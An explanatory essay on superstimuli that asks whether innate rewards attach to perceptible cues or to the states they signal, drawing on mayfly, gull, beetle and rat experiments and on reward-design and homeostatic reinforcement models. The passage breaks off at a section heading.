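# Superstimuli and what innate rewards attach to: cues or the states they signal

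## What a superstimulus is, and the question it raises about drives

A superstimulus is a stimulus that triggers an animal's response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, usually call it a "supernormal stimulus". The textbook case is the gull chick that pecks harder at a striped red rod than at a lifelike model of its parent's head, and writers have since applied the idea to sweetened food, pornography and social media. Superstimuli raise a question about drives, the built-in motives that move animals to eat, mate or seek company. A drive might be directed at the features that trigger it, at the condition those features used to indicate, or at something the individual has learned to care about. These occur together in ordinary surroundings, but artificial objects can present one without the others.

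Mayflies are a clear example. They grow up in water, and the adults live only long enough to mate and lay eggs. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species near Budapest that swarmed, mated and laid eggs on a dry road a few metres from the creek they had emerged from. Each female carries between 6,000 and 9,000 eggs, and eggs laid on asphalt die. To find what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of plastic, foil and cloth on the road and counted how many landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. At the height of one evening's swarm, 166 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil.

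The black plastic differed from the other surfaces in how strongly it polarized light. Sunlight vibrates in all directions, but the light reflected by a smooth, dark, level surface such as a pond vibrates mostly horizontally. The degree of polarization was 55 per cent for the plastic, 9 per cent for the matt black cloth and 3 per cent for the foil. Darkness alone did not explain the choice, since the cloth was about as dark as the plastic but drew almost no insects. Warmth did not explain it either, because the surfaces were equally warm. The mayflies ignored the plastic when the researchers held it upright, but the swarm followed when they carried it slowly along, level with the ground.

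These trials compared artificial surfaces only with one another, so they show what mayflies respond to, but not that a road attracts them more than a creek does. Robertson and Horváth (2018) compare such surfaces with water in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*. Natural water reaches a degree of polarization of roughly 30 to 80 per cent, while glass, asphalt and black car paint reach 80 to 100 per cent at the most favourable angle, and water insects prefer to lay eggs on the more strongly polarizing surface. But when Robertson and Horváth trapped insects at night beside tributaries of the Hudson, most of the water-insect families they analysed chose between lamps by their unpolarized light. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* reports that it remains unclear how much dragonflies rely on polarization compared with other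 signs of water.

### Cues, states and checks

An innate reward is an evolved response that makes an animal seek or repeat whatever triggers it. A cue is a perceptible feature that triggers such a response, such as horizontally polarized light for a mayfly or sweetness for a person. The tracked state is the condition the cue signalled while the response evolved. Horizontally polarized light signalled open water where eggs could hatch, and sweetness signalled usable energy.

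A surrogate is anything that carries a cue without the state the cue tracks, whether or not it exaggerates the cue. From the angle that Kriska and colleagues used, dry asphalt had a degree of polarization of about 31 per cent, at the bottom of the range for natural water. A dry road may therefore deceive mayflies without exaggerating the cue. Plastic waste also deceives and kills fish, turtles and seabirds by resembling prey in colour, shape and motion, according to *Comparative cognition for conservationists*. Biologists call such situations evolutionary traps, while writers on human behaviour more often speak of mismatch. According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, this split in vocabulary has kept researchers from looking closely at the cues behind human cases.

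A check is a later signal that raises or lowers the value an animal first gave to a cue, as when the gut detects sugar, or fails to, after a sweet taste. Learned value is how much an individual has come to value something through its own experience, such as a dog's fondness for the rattle of its lead. Neither can help a mayfly much, because it typically dies after laying its eggs and can't lay again.

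### Why selection builds rewards on cues

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so one might expect animals to care about descendants and to treat food, water and sex as mere means. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out when such an animal would do best. In their model an agent faces an option, say a meal that a jealous rival is guarding. Taking it leads to success (survival and reproduction) with probability p, and leaving it with probability q. The agent sees noisy signs of both and forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and let the act of eating be worth y in itself. The agent then eats whenever

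y + δ > 0,

whereas its fitness is highest if it eats whenever the true difference p − q is above zero. With flawless estimates the best y is zero, and the agent eats only because eating helps. With imperfect estimates some other value of y does better, except in special cases.

Real estimates are imperfect because mutation and selection cannot easily put facts into a brain. A mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and if carrots are good for the animal, the liking will spread. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body is much harder. Samuelson and Swinkels add that a reward for an action need only cover the part of the action's value that the animal does not work out for itself. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

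Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar result by dividing the relevant information into two kinds. Some facts, such as the usefulness of fatty food, stayed constant through evolutionary time, so selection could build them into what animals like. Others, such as where the prey is today, only the individual can find out. They use a mate's smell as an example of a cue. The match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's fitness, but nobody is born knowing about it or can see it. Compatible partners do apparently smell good, however, and genes can connect a motive only to something that a sense or organ registers, such as this smell.

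So the argument explains why rewards attach to something more immediate than offspring, but it doesn't settle how immediate. For example, the tongue detects sweetness and the gut detects sugar, and a reward could depend on either signal or both.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes simulated creatures that learn from a reward function, a rule that converts their condition into a learning signal. Their lives were scored by a separate measure of fitness. If h is the life history of a creature that learns from reward function r, and F(h) is its fitness, then the optimal reward function is the r that maximizes the average of F(h) across the environments the creature might be born into. The researchers searched for it by trying thousands of candidates.

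In one experiment, a simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added a point of fitness. Drinking added none, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 candidate reward functions, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so quenching thirst while hungry raised the creature's reward by 0.04 even though it added no fitness itself. Every candidate that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the creature neglected to eat.

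A second experiment hid food in boxes, and the creature had to eat while a box was half open. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than the other conditions a hungry creature could be in. Creatures with that reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and ate at nearly full speed once food appeared. Creatures with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

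Given endless time, the learning method would eventually find the best behaviour for any reward, so fitness-based rewards presumably do worse because a life is short. Sorg, Singh and Lewis draw the general lesson for engineers in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, which is that a designer can benefit from giving a limited artificial agent goals that differ from the designer's own. In the simulations, the innate reward captured what held in every world (thirst prevents eating), while learned value captured what varied (which corner has the water). But none of these worlds contained a surrogate. The program always reported thirst correctly, and nothing quenched it falsely. The experiments therefore support innate rewards for things other than fitness, but give no evidence on whether such rewards follow a cue or the state behind it.

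### What the frog's tongue is for

Philosophers have debated the same ambiguity in frogs. A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly and usually food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the dispute over what the frog's brain state represents. Ruth Millikan holds that it represents frog food, because the prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that the frog's eye does not react to nutritional value, and that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. If a frog snaps at a passing pellet, it has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

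Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot decide whether a frog snaps at flies or at small dark moving things. If the two always coincided, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that a trait survives because of the effects that actually helped. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. This reply rules out side effects, but it doesn't decide between the two descriptions of the frog. Detecting small dark things helped ancestral frogs by getting them fed, so both the detecting and the feeding are part of why the trait survived.

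Paul Pietroski made the problem clearer with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from them. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state a kimu has when it sees red means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds this hard to believe, since a kimu would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

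Both sides agree about what the kimu would do but disagree about how to describe it. The same problem affects the phrase "what the drive is for", which can mean either the effect that explains why the drive survived or the feature that controls it now. David Papineau, another philosopher in the dispute, thinks there may be no determinate answer for creatures without distinct beliefs and desires. The gap between the effect and the feature is familiar in people, who, as the encyclopedia notes, might want sex and not babies.

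Experiments can help answer three narrower questions. The first is what triggers the response, which for the frog is a small dark moving shape. The second is what rewards the animal, meaning what makes it repeat the behavior. To find out, one would have to see whether a frog keeps snapping after several mouthfuls of pellet. The third is what the animal wants, meaning what it would work for, plan around, or choose if it knew what it was getting. People confuse these questions when they infer from a strong reaction to a picture or a taste that the subject wanted the picture or taste itself.

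Machine learning has a similar distinction between reward and wanting. In actor-critic systems, an actor picks actions and a critic learns to predict reward. *Reward Function Design* explains that such a system generally judges a far-sighted plan by the critic's learned estimate, not by the reward function. Training moves the estimate closer to the reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

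### A test with four conditions

To learn what a drive responds to, an experimenter has to separate the cue from the state it signals. That gives four conditions: the cue without the state, the state without the cue, both together, and a cue that the subject knows to be false. Three views of innate reward make different predictions about these conditions. On the first view, the reward stays attached to the cue. On the second, the cue triggers the response, but later checks revise its value. On the third, innate rewards mainly train learned concepts, such as "a meal" or "a friend who likes me", and those concepts then motivate behavior.

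| Condition | Rewards bind to cues | Checks correct the value of cues | Rewards train learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue without state | Full response, which lasts; stronger still if the cue is exaggerated | Full response at first, then a decline as the checks fail | Strong pull if the subject takes the thing for what it values; weak if not |
| State without cue | No response | Little response at first; liking grows for whatever regularly precedes the state | Pursuit, provided the subject recognises the thing it values |
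| Both together | Same response as to the cue alone | Response holds or grows | Pursuit, even when the cue is out of sight |
| Cue known to be false | No change | No change until the checks have failed | Wanting drops at once, though a reflex to the cue may remain |

At a first encounter with a surrogate, a reward bound to the cue and a reward open to correction produce the same behaviour, so a single trial cannot distinguish them. Repeated trials are also hard to interpret because animals tire of many things they meet often, including real ones. A declining response to the surrogate is evidence of a check against the real state only if the decline is steeper than when cue and state occur together. The last condition requires a subject who can understand that the cue is false, which in practice mostly means a person. The experimenter also has to measure the reflex and the wanting separately.

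By this standard, the mayflies on the road are weaker evidence than they seem. They respond to a cue, polarized light, in the absence of the state it signals, but each mayfly responds only once and then dies. Its behaviour would be the same whether its reward was permanently attached to polarized light or could have been corrected by a single failed brood.

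## The view that drives bind to cues: evidence from gulls, eggs and decoys

The cue view holds that an innate reward stays attached to its cue, whatever the cue signals. The usual argument for it comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology. They argued that animals execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. Natural selection kept certain responses because they helped ancestors breed, but an animal inherits the responses without the reasons for them. A gull chick pecks at red because ancestors that did so got fed. The chick doesn't need to represent feeding, parents or survival. If this is right, whatever matches the cue best will draw the strongest response, even an artificial object competing with a parent or a mate.

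Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, extends the argument to people in *Supernormal Stimuli*. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, and that people now make things that trigger those instincts. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed animals, television and speeches about menacing enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, give ice cream as a similar example.

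Barrett's remedy is self-control. People have brains large enough to override an instinct, and Barrett (2010) calls recognising a superstimulus the most important step. This is still a cue view, with self-control added. Knowing that a picture is only a picture helps someone resist it, but they may be as strongly attracted to it as before.

Barrett also thinks that animals meet superstimuli mostly when experimenters build them. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts*, a report on the book, goes further and describes them as occurring only in the laboratory. But surrogates also occur without experimenters, as mayflies on ordinary roads show. So do exaggerated cues, since cuckoo hosts feed a chick whose gape is larger and more colourful than those of their own young.

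### Tinbergen's gull chicks

Much of the evidence comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that innate behaviour responds to a few parts of a situation and ignores the rest, even when the animal's senses register the rest. He called the effective parts sign stimuli. Male three-spined sticklebacks, for example, develop red bellies in spring and drive other males from their territories. When Tinbergen put models into more than 20 territories, the males attacked those with red undersides much more intensely than those without, and the exact shape of the model mattered little. The ornithologist David Lack found that robins attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown.

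A male stickleback that had grown up alone reacted to the models as other males did, before it had ever seen another stickleback, so it had not learned this cue from experience. But a partial imitation that can substitute for a rival is weaker evidence for the cue view than an object that draws a stronger response than the real thing. The standard example of that stronger response comes from gull chicks.

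A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. The chick pecks at the spot and the parent brings up food. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed heads, one with its red spot painted yellow. Two chicks he had taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other.

Tinbergen extended the test with cardboard heads whose patches differed in colour and position, and he and A. C. Perdeck published a longer series of tests in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks one slightly altered model after another and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a slender red stick that hardly resembled a head. It had a pointed end and three white bands just behind the point.

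Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related gull on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked a rod three millimetres across 21.7 times on average, 27 per cent more than the 17.1 times they pecked a flat card head in profile.

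However, it drew more pecks than a picture of a head, and it might not draw more than a parent would. In another of Ross-Smith's experiments, with chicks that had spent time in the nest, the heavier and presumably older chicks tended to peck less at flat models and more at solid models and real heads.

In the data on the red spot that Tinbergen first published, in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009, *Tinbergen revisited*). Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted his figures to compensate, but never repeated the experiment with that flaw corrected.

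Carel ten Cate also traced how Tinbergen retold the study. According to the summary of that essay reproduced by Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, the later accounts departed further and further from the data, including on when and how Tinbergen had done the experiment. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, a Dutch article written after 1953, Tinbergen presents the 1948 work as evidence that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects when they beg. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, even says that the red dot was necessary for pecking, although Goethe's chicks had already pecked 26 times at a bill with no red on it.

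ten Cate's group made replicas of the original models and ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, red was not the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the ranking of the others did not change. Tinbergen's guess about his mistake was therefore right, and the preference for red is real.

The replication also found that extra exposure to the red-patched model caused a disproportionate loss of interest in it. Pecking at cardboard brings no food, so the chicks may have lost interest because they weren't fed, or they may simply have habituated, as animals do to anything they meet repeatedly. Comparing them with a second group that got food whenever they pecked would help distinguish the two explanations.

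Another weakness of hand-held models is that the person holding them may move the favoured one more temptingly. In *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, Collias and Collias (1957) avoided this by cutting two bill-shaped holes in a card and lighting both from behind with one lamp, which flashed about 85 times a minute as a substitute for movement. Adult Franklin's gulls have red bills. Seventeen incubator-hatched chicks pecked 3,150 times at a red bill and 633 times at a green one beside it, and another group of 18 pecked 1,076 times at red and 143 times at white. The red bill was dimmer than the white and brighter than the green, so the chicks were not simply choosing the brighter or the dimmer light.

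One of these chicks pecked a red bill 575 times in six three-minute tests without getting any food. This persistence fits the view that drives bind to cues, although the chick's pecking fell from 204 pecks in its third test to 37 in its last. Collias and Collias eventually shortened the tests to one minute to keep the chicks motivated.

### What the rod resembles

Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a rod might look more like what a chick sees than a head in profile does. A chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the red spot looks like a long thin mark. Ross-Smith tested this explanation with a card model of the underside of a gull's head, which drew 16.2 pecks in 30 seconds, no more than the profile did. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red spot also peck more at such rods, so the preference is probably older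 than the spot.

To find out which features mattered, Ross-Smith made card heads that each had one feature of the rod and showed them to 22 incubator-hatched chicks.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
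| Rod | 20.9 |

The separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5 over the plain head. Ethologists call this pattern heterogeneous summation. The chicks behaved more as if each feature separately increased their pecking, as one would expect if the response attached to separate cues. A chick that compared the object with an inner picture of a parent should peck less as the object looks less like one.

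The white stripes produced most of the rod's effect, yet none of the large gulls in this group has a white stripe on its bill, so the rod is hard to describe as an exaggerated bill. Ross-Smith suggests that it resembles food. Young chicks on Flat Holm eat ragworms, which are thin, reddish and ringed, and the chicks in her feeding experiments chose items that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. In an earlier study by Michael Conover and Donald Miller, chicks peeped at model heads but were fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking them vigorously. They may have been calling to a parent when they saw the heads and trying to eat the rods.

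Terns offer a loose parallel. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that chicks pecked more at red, blue and silver than at orange, yellow, green, black or white. Adults have red bills, not blue or silver ones, but silver is similar to the colour of the small fish they bring to the nest.

If the food explanation is right, the rod stands in for a worm, and the experiment compared two separate cues to a meal, a worm-like object and a parent's bill. It would still show that chicks respond to a cue without the state it signals, because a painted knitting needle provides no food. But it would not show that exaggerating a cue strengthens the response, as the textbook account claims. Ross-Smith could not rule out the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's proposal that the rod excites the chick's visual system by an accident of wiring, in which case its special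 appeal would not correspond to anything in the chick's environment.

The rod's advantage also varied with what else the chicks saw. In another experiment, Ross-Smith removed the rod's features one at a time, so that five of the six models had at least three of them. The plain head now drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith thinks that so many attractive models raised the chicks' pecking in general.

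Other results suggest that exaggerating a feature doesn't always increase pecking. Ross-Smith tried rods from 1 to 12 millimetres across, and chicks pecked most at those between 3 and 4.5 millimetres. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, tested an extremely long, thin bill on nine chicks of another species. They pecked at it 20.7 times a minute, against 26.8 for a bill of normal shape. These chicks varied in age and knew their parents, and nine birds are too few to establish a small difference. Still, the result agrees with Ross-Smith's finding that length and thinness contribute almost nothing by themselves.

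### Eggs and beer bottles

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, looked for exaggerated preferences in adult gulls. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs in the 1950s and 1960s, including giant, square and glass ones, and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. He and his students put them in place of real eggs, or outside the nest, and watched what the birds did. The gulls did not retrieve flat eggs, and square ones were unpopular, but the birds made great efforts to get big objects with rounded corners back into the nest.

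Spots and colours mattered little to the gulls, according to the Groningen account. Ross-Smith, however, lists herring gulls among the species that respond supernormally to particular egg colours as well as sizes. The Groningen account gives no counts, so colour may have had some effect, but much less than size. Barrett describes birds that lay small, pale blue, speckled eggs but preferred to sit on giant bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots. All three sources report that some birds prefer eggs unlike any their species lays.

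Within the natural range of egg sizes, a gull that took most care of its largest eggs would probably have benefited, because chicks from larger eggs tend to be in better condition. A giant wooden egg triggers the same preference but contains no chick. The gull cannot quickly learn this, because even a real egg takes about four weeks to hatch.

Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara, in Western Australia. They then laid four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males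 mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers moved it, even though ants were biting one male's genitals.

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from its small bumps. Beer was not the attraction, since the WGBH story notes that the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the neck. The behaviour was not confined to one roadside, as *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) includes a photograph of four beetles on a single bottle at Shark Bay.

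Gwynne and Rentz's trial shows that males can mistake a bottle for a mate. Because the trial included no females, it doesn't show that males would choose a bottle over a female, though writers often present the bottle as a superstimulus. Testing for that preference would require offering males a bottle and a female together.

The males' refusal to leave is the stronger evidence, because it means that failing to mate did not quickly end the attempt. But they may have stayed because the shiny brown surface was itself rewarding, or because males normally stop mating only when they receive some signal from the female, such as her movements or the completion of the act. A bottle would never give that signal, so a male could keep trying without finding the bottle more rewarding than a female.

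### Why exaggeration can win

In the 1930s, the psychologist Kenneth Spence worked out why an animal might respond more strongly to something other than the natural object. If the animal had learned or inherited a picture of that object, the object itself should get the strongest response. Rewarding an animal for responding to one stimulus also makes it more likely to respond to similar ones, and this tendency weakens as the similarity decreases. When the animal gets nothing for responding to another stimulus, it develops a tendency to hold back, which spreads and weakens in the same way. Spence proposed that the animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

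Suppose that a patch can have any redness from 0 to 100, and that an animal gets food for pecking at 50 and none for pecking at 40. Let the tendency to respond be a bell curve centred on 50 with a height of 1, and the tendency to hold back a bell curve centred on 40 with a height of 0.5. Both have a standard deviation, or width, of 10. The net response R to a patch of redness x is then

R(x) = exp(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 40)²/200).

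| Redness | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (never rewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 50 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 53 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 60 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |
| 65 | 0.325 | 0.022 | 0.303 |

The net response peaks near 53, a value for which the animal has never received food. Around 50 the first curve is almost flat, so a slightly redder patch barely reduces the animal's tendency to respond. The second curve falls steeply there, so the same change reduces the tendency to hold back by more. The response at 53 is only slightly stronger than at 50, and by 60 it is weaker than at 50.

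Psychologists call this effect peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as widespread in laboratory animals and trace its first demonstration to Hanson's experiment with pigeons in the late 1950s. The birds got a reward for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and less or nothing for responding to a very similar colour. They then responded most to a wavelength slightly past 550, on the side away from the second colour.

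Newly hatched chicks have had no such training. Ross-Smith's incubator chicks had never seen a bill, so they could not have learned which kind brings food. If their preference has a similar cause, selection over many generations must have taken the place of training. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that selection can be lopsided in the same way. A nest contains plenty of faint, dull objects that are not bills, and chicks that pecked at them would have wasted effort and missed meals. But it contained nothing much redder or more boldly marked than a bill, so chicks that preferred such things would not have been at a disadvantage. Selection would therefore have shifted the response away from dull objects without opposing a preference for exaggerated ones.

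Gulls' responses to bills and eggs both fit this proposal. Ross-Smith found that small or blurred red spots drew fewer pecks than medium ones, while large spots drew as many as medium ones. Selection would have acted against gulls that neglected a good egg for a small one or a pebble, but not against a preference for giant wooden eggs, which gulls had never encountered before the experiments. A bias could also arise without any history of punishment on one side. Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist used simple neural networks to show that recognition systems can have hidden preferences for stimuli they have never encountered, and that these preferences can make signals more extreme even when the exaggeration serves no purpose.

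Peak shift explains why an animal might prefer more of something it already responds to, but it less easily explains a preference for something new. For example, female least auklets, small seabirds without crests, prefer males that researchers have fitted with the crest of a related species. The stripes on the rod raise the same difficulty, because they are its most effective feature and no parent has them. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the stripes worked by adding contrast. If chicks respond to contrast, the striped rod has more of something that real bills also have, and peak shift can explain the preference. Peak shift isn't needed if chicks respond to the stripes because they resemble the rings of a worm.

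Gulls haven't evolved striped bills, even though chicks respond strongly to them. Ross-Smith suggests that a bill that attracted chicks too strongly could delay them in turning from pecking it to the food. Constant pecking also uses energy. The red pigment in the spot comes from the diet and gives a mate some indication of the bird's health, which white stripes might not do.

### Releasing a response and rewarding an animal

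A strong response can reveal little about what an animal wants. Hanson's pigeons had learned to peck coloured lights for the reward that followed, but in the final test they pecked most at a colour that had never been paired with a reward. Someone who watched only that test might wrongly conclude that they wanted that colour.

The gull experiments face the same difficulty. Tinbergen, Ross-Smith, Hailman and the Colliases all placed the model in front of the chick and counted pecks. This measures what triggers the response (ethologists say "releases"), not what rewards the chick. In the nest, pecking at a bill also gets the chick food, so red may set off the pecking while food may be what keeps the chick pecking from day to day. An experimenter could test this by making the model appear only when the chick does something unrelated to feeding, such as stepping on a plate. If the chick then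 steps on the plate more and more often, the sight of the model is a reward.

Egg retrieval comes closer to this, because the gull must work to bring the egg under its body. But rolling an egg back into the nest is an innate response to an egg lying outside it, so a bigger egg might trigger more vigorous rolling without being more satisfying to sit on. We could say that the egg's size rewarded the gull only if the gull learned a new action to get the bigger egg.

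Experimenters have used such a method with Siamese fighting fish. Barrett mentions that a male will beat itself against the glass when it sees its reflection, which shows that the sight releases an attack. In the 1960s psychologists, beginning with Travis Thompson, trained males to swim through a ring to see their reflection. The fish gained no territory and drove off no rival, so the sight of an opponent was rewarding without the state it normally signals. This supports the cue view more directly than any count of pecks. However, a reflection looks like a complete, moving fish that threatens back, rather than a simplified or exaggerated feature, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the appearance is needed to reward the animal.

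More recent work on gulls still measures responses to objects that researchers supply. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* reports that natural differences in spot size on a dummy head strongly affected how intensely chicks begged. Rare Bird Alert's *Young gulls brown plumage acts a no threat signal to adults* describes a test at 120 nests on Kent Island in Canada. The researchers placed plastic gulls with juvenile, intermediate or adult plumage near the nests, and used a model goose for comparison. Because plastic gulls don't behave, the researchers could isolate the effect of plumage, and the results supported the idea that brown feathers mark a young bird as no threat. An adult's restraint towards a brown decoy shows which cue controls its aggression, but not whether it finds any of the decoys rewarding.

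Most of the famous experiments also used very young or isolated animals, to exclude learning. That is the right way to show that a response is innate, but it may exaggerate how firmly the response stays attached to the cue in ordinary life. Tinbergen's 1948 review describes a male cichlid, a small freshwater fish, that a researcher named Seitz raised away from others of its species. It courted very simple models, such as a silvery ball, while males that had grown up normally never courted any model, however accurate. But the isolated male and the normal ones fought in response to the same simple features: a flattened, glossy silver or blue shape with spots. In this species, experience had changed what released courtship but not what released fighting.

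## The view that drives are corrected by what follows the cue

If growing up among its own species can stop a cichlid from courting a silvery ball, experience may also weaken animals' responses to other surrogates. On the correction view, a cue gives an animal only a first estimate of something's value, which bodily consequences then confirm or cancel.

Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt and gulls that sit on wooden eggs are poor tests of this view, because neither gets any prompt sign of its mistake. Food is a fairer test, because an animal eats many times and its body detects the effects of each meal within minutes or hours.

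### Reward as a fall in need

Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that food rewards an animal by reducing a bodily need. But food injected into a vein reduces the need without rewarding the animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rescue Hull's idea by adding an estimate. In their model the body has a set point, an ideal level for quantities such as glucose and temperature, and the drive D grows with the body's distance from it. If the body is in condition H and a meal changes it by K, the reward r is the fall in drive:

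r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Digestion is slow, however, and the brain's reward system reacts to food at once. The animal therefore relies on an estimate of K, written K̂, which it gets from taste and smell:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂).

The body still changes by the true K. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin to an overestimate.

Suppose only energy matters, the set point is 100, and the drive is (100 − H)², where H is the animal's energy level. A hungry animal at H = 80 then has a drive of 400.

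| Food | Expected effect, K̂ | Expected drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | (100 − 90)² = 100 | 300 |
| Sweetener at first taste | 12 | (100 − 92)² = 64 | 336 |
| Sweetener after full correction | 0 | (100 − 80)² = 400 | 0 |

At first the animal prefers the sweetener, although it leaves the body at 80. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, add a rule that moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the actual effect on the body after each taste. If the fraction is one half, the estimate for the sweetener drops from 12 to 6 to 3, and its reward from 336 to 204 to 111. The animal would prefer fruit from the second taste onwards.

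Value in this model also depends on need. At H = 95, the same fruit would take the animal as far above the set point as it had been below, so there would be no reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided it weights later rewards less than earlier ones. The proof requires an unbiased estimate, and a surrogate biases the estimate.

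To explain overeating, they add a term T for very rich foods, which does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

At the set point, fruit worth 10 would give a reward of −100, but adding a T of 150 would raise that to +50. Simulated animals whose reward included T ate past the set point and stayed above it. Including T brings the model closer to the cue view, because no bodily consequence corrects this part of the reward. A sweetener with its own T would still give that much reward after its estimate had fallen to zero.

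An older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate also only partly fits the correction view. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in another. The first group switched to the yellow key until their thirst was gone, but the second never did. Yet when the experimenters divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the division. Water in the stomach could therefore help end the pecking without rewarding it. If animals come to value whatever precedes relief, the second group should have learned to value the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin's model matches their behaviour only because it sets the estimate for untasted water at zero. Sugar may be different, since the gut can detect it on its own.

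Correction also has to target the right thing. Rats treat the tastes of lithium chloride and ordinary salt, sodium chloride, as almost identical, as Spector (2015) notes in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*. In a ten-minute test by Fortin and Roitman, rats short of sodium drank about equal amounts of the two and largely ignored potassium chloride. Duriez and colleagues fitted simulated rats to these results, then gave them only lithium chloride. Within 25 simulated minutes, the estimate for the salty taste had fallen almost to zero, and the simulated rats were no more likely to drink lithium chloride than potassium chloride. This result is a prediction about real rats.

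When the simulated rats had both sodium and lithium, their estimate settled at about half of sodium's true value. The correction applied to the taste, which the two salts share, so lithium made sodium less attractive. An animal can give up a surrogate and keep the real thing only if it can tell them apart. *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions* reports that living mice similarly avoid ordinary salt after drinking lithium chloride and falling ill.

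### A disliked cue that became attractive

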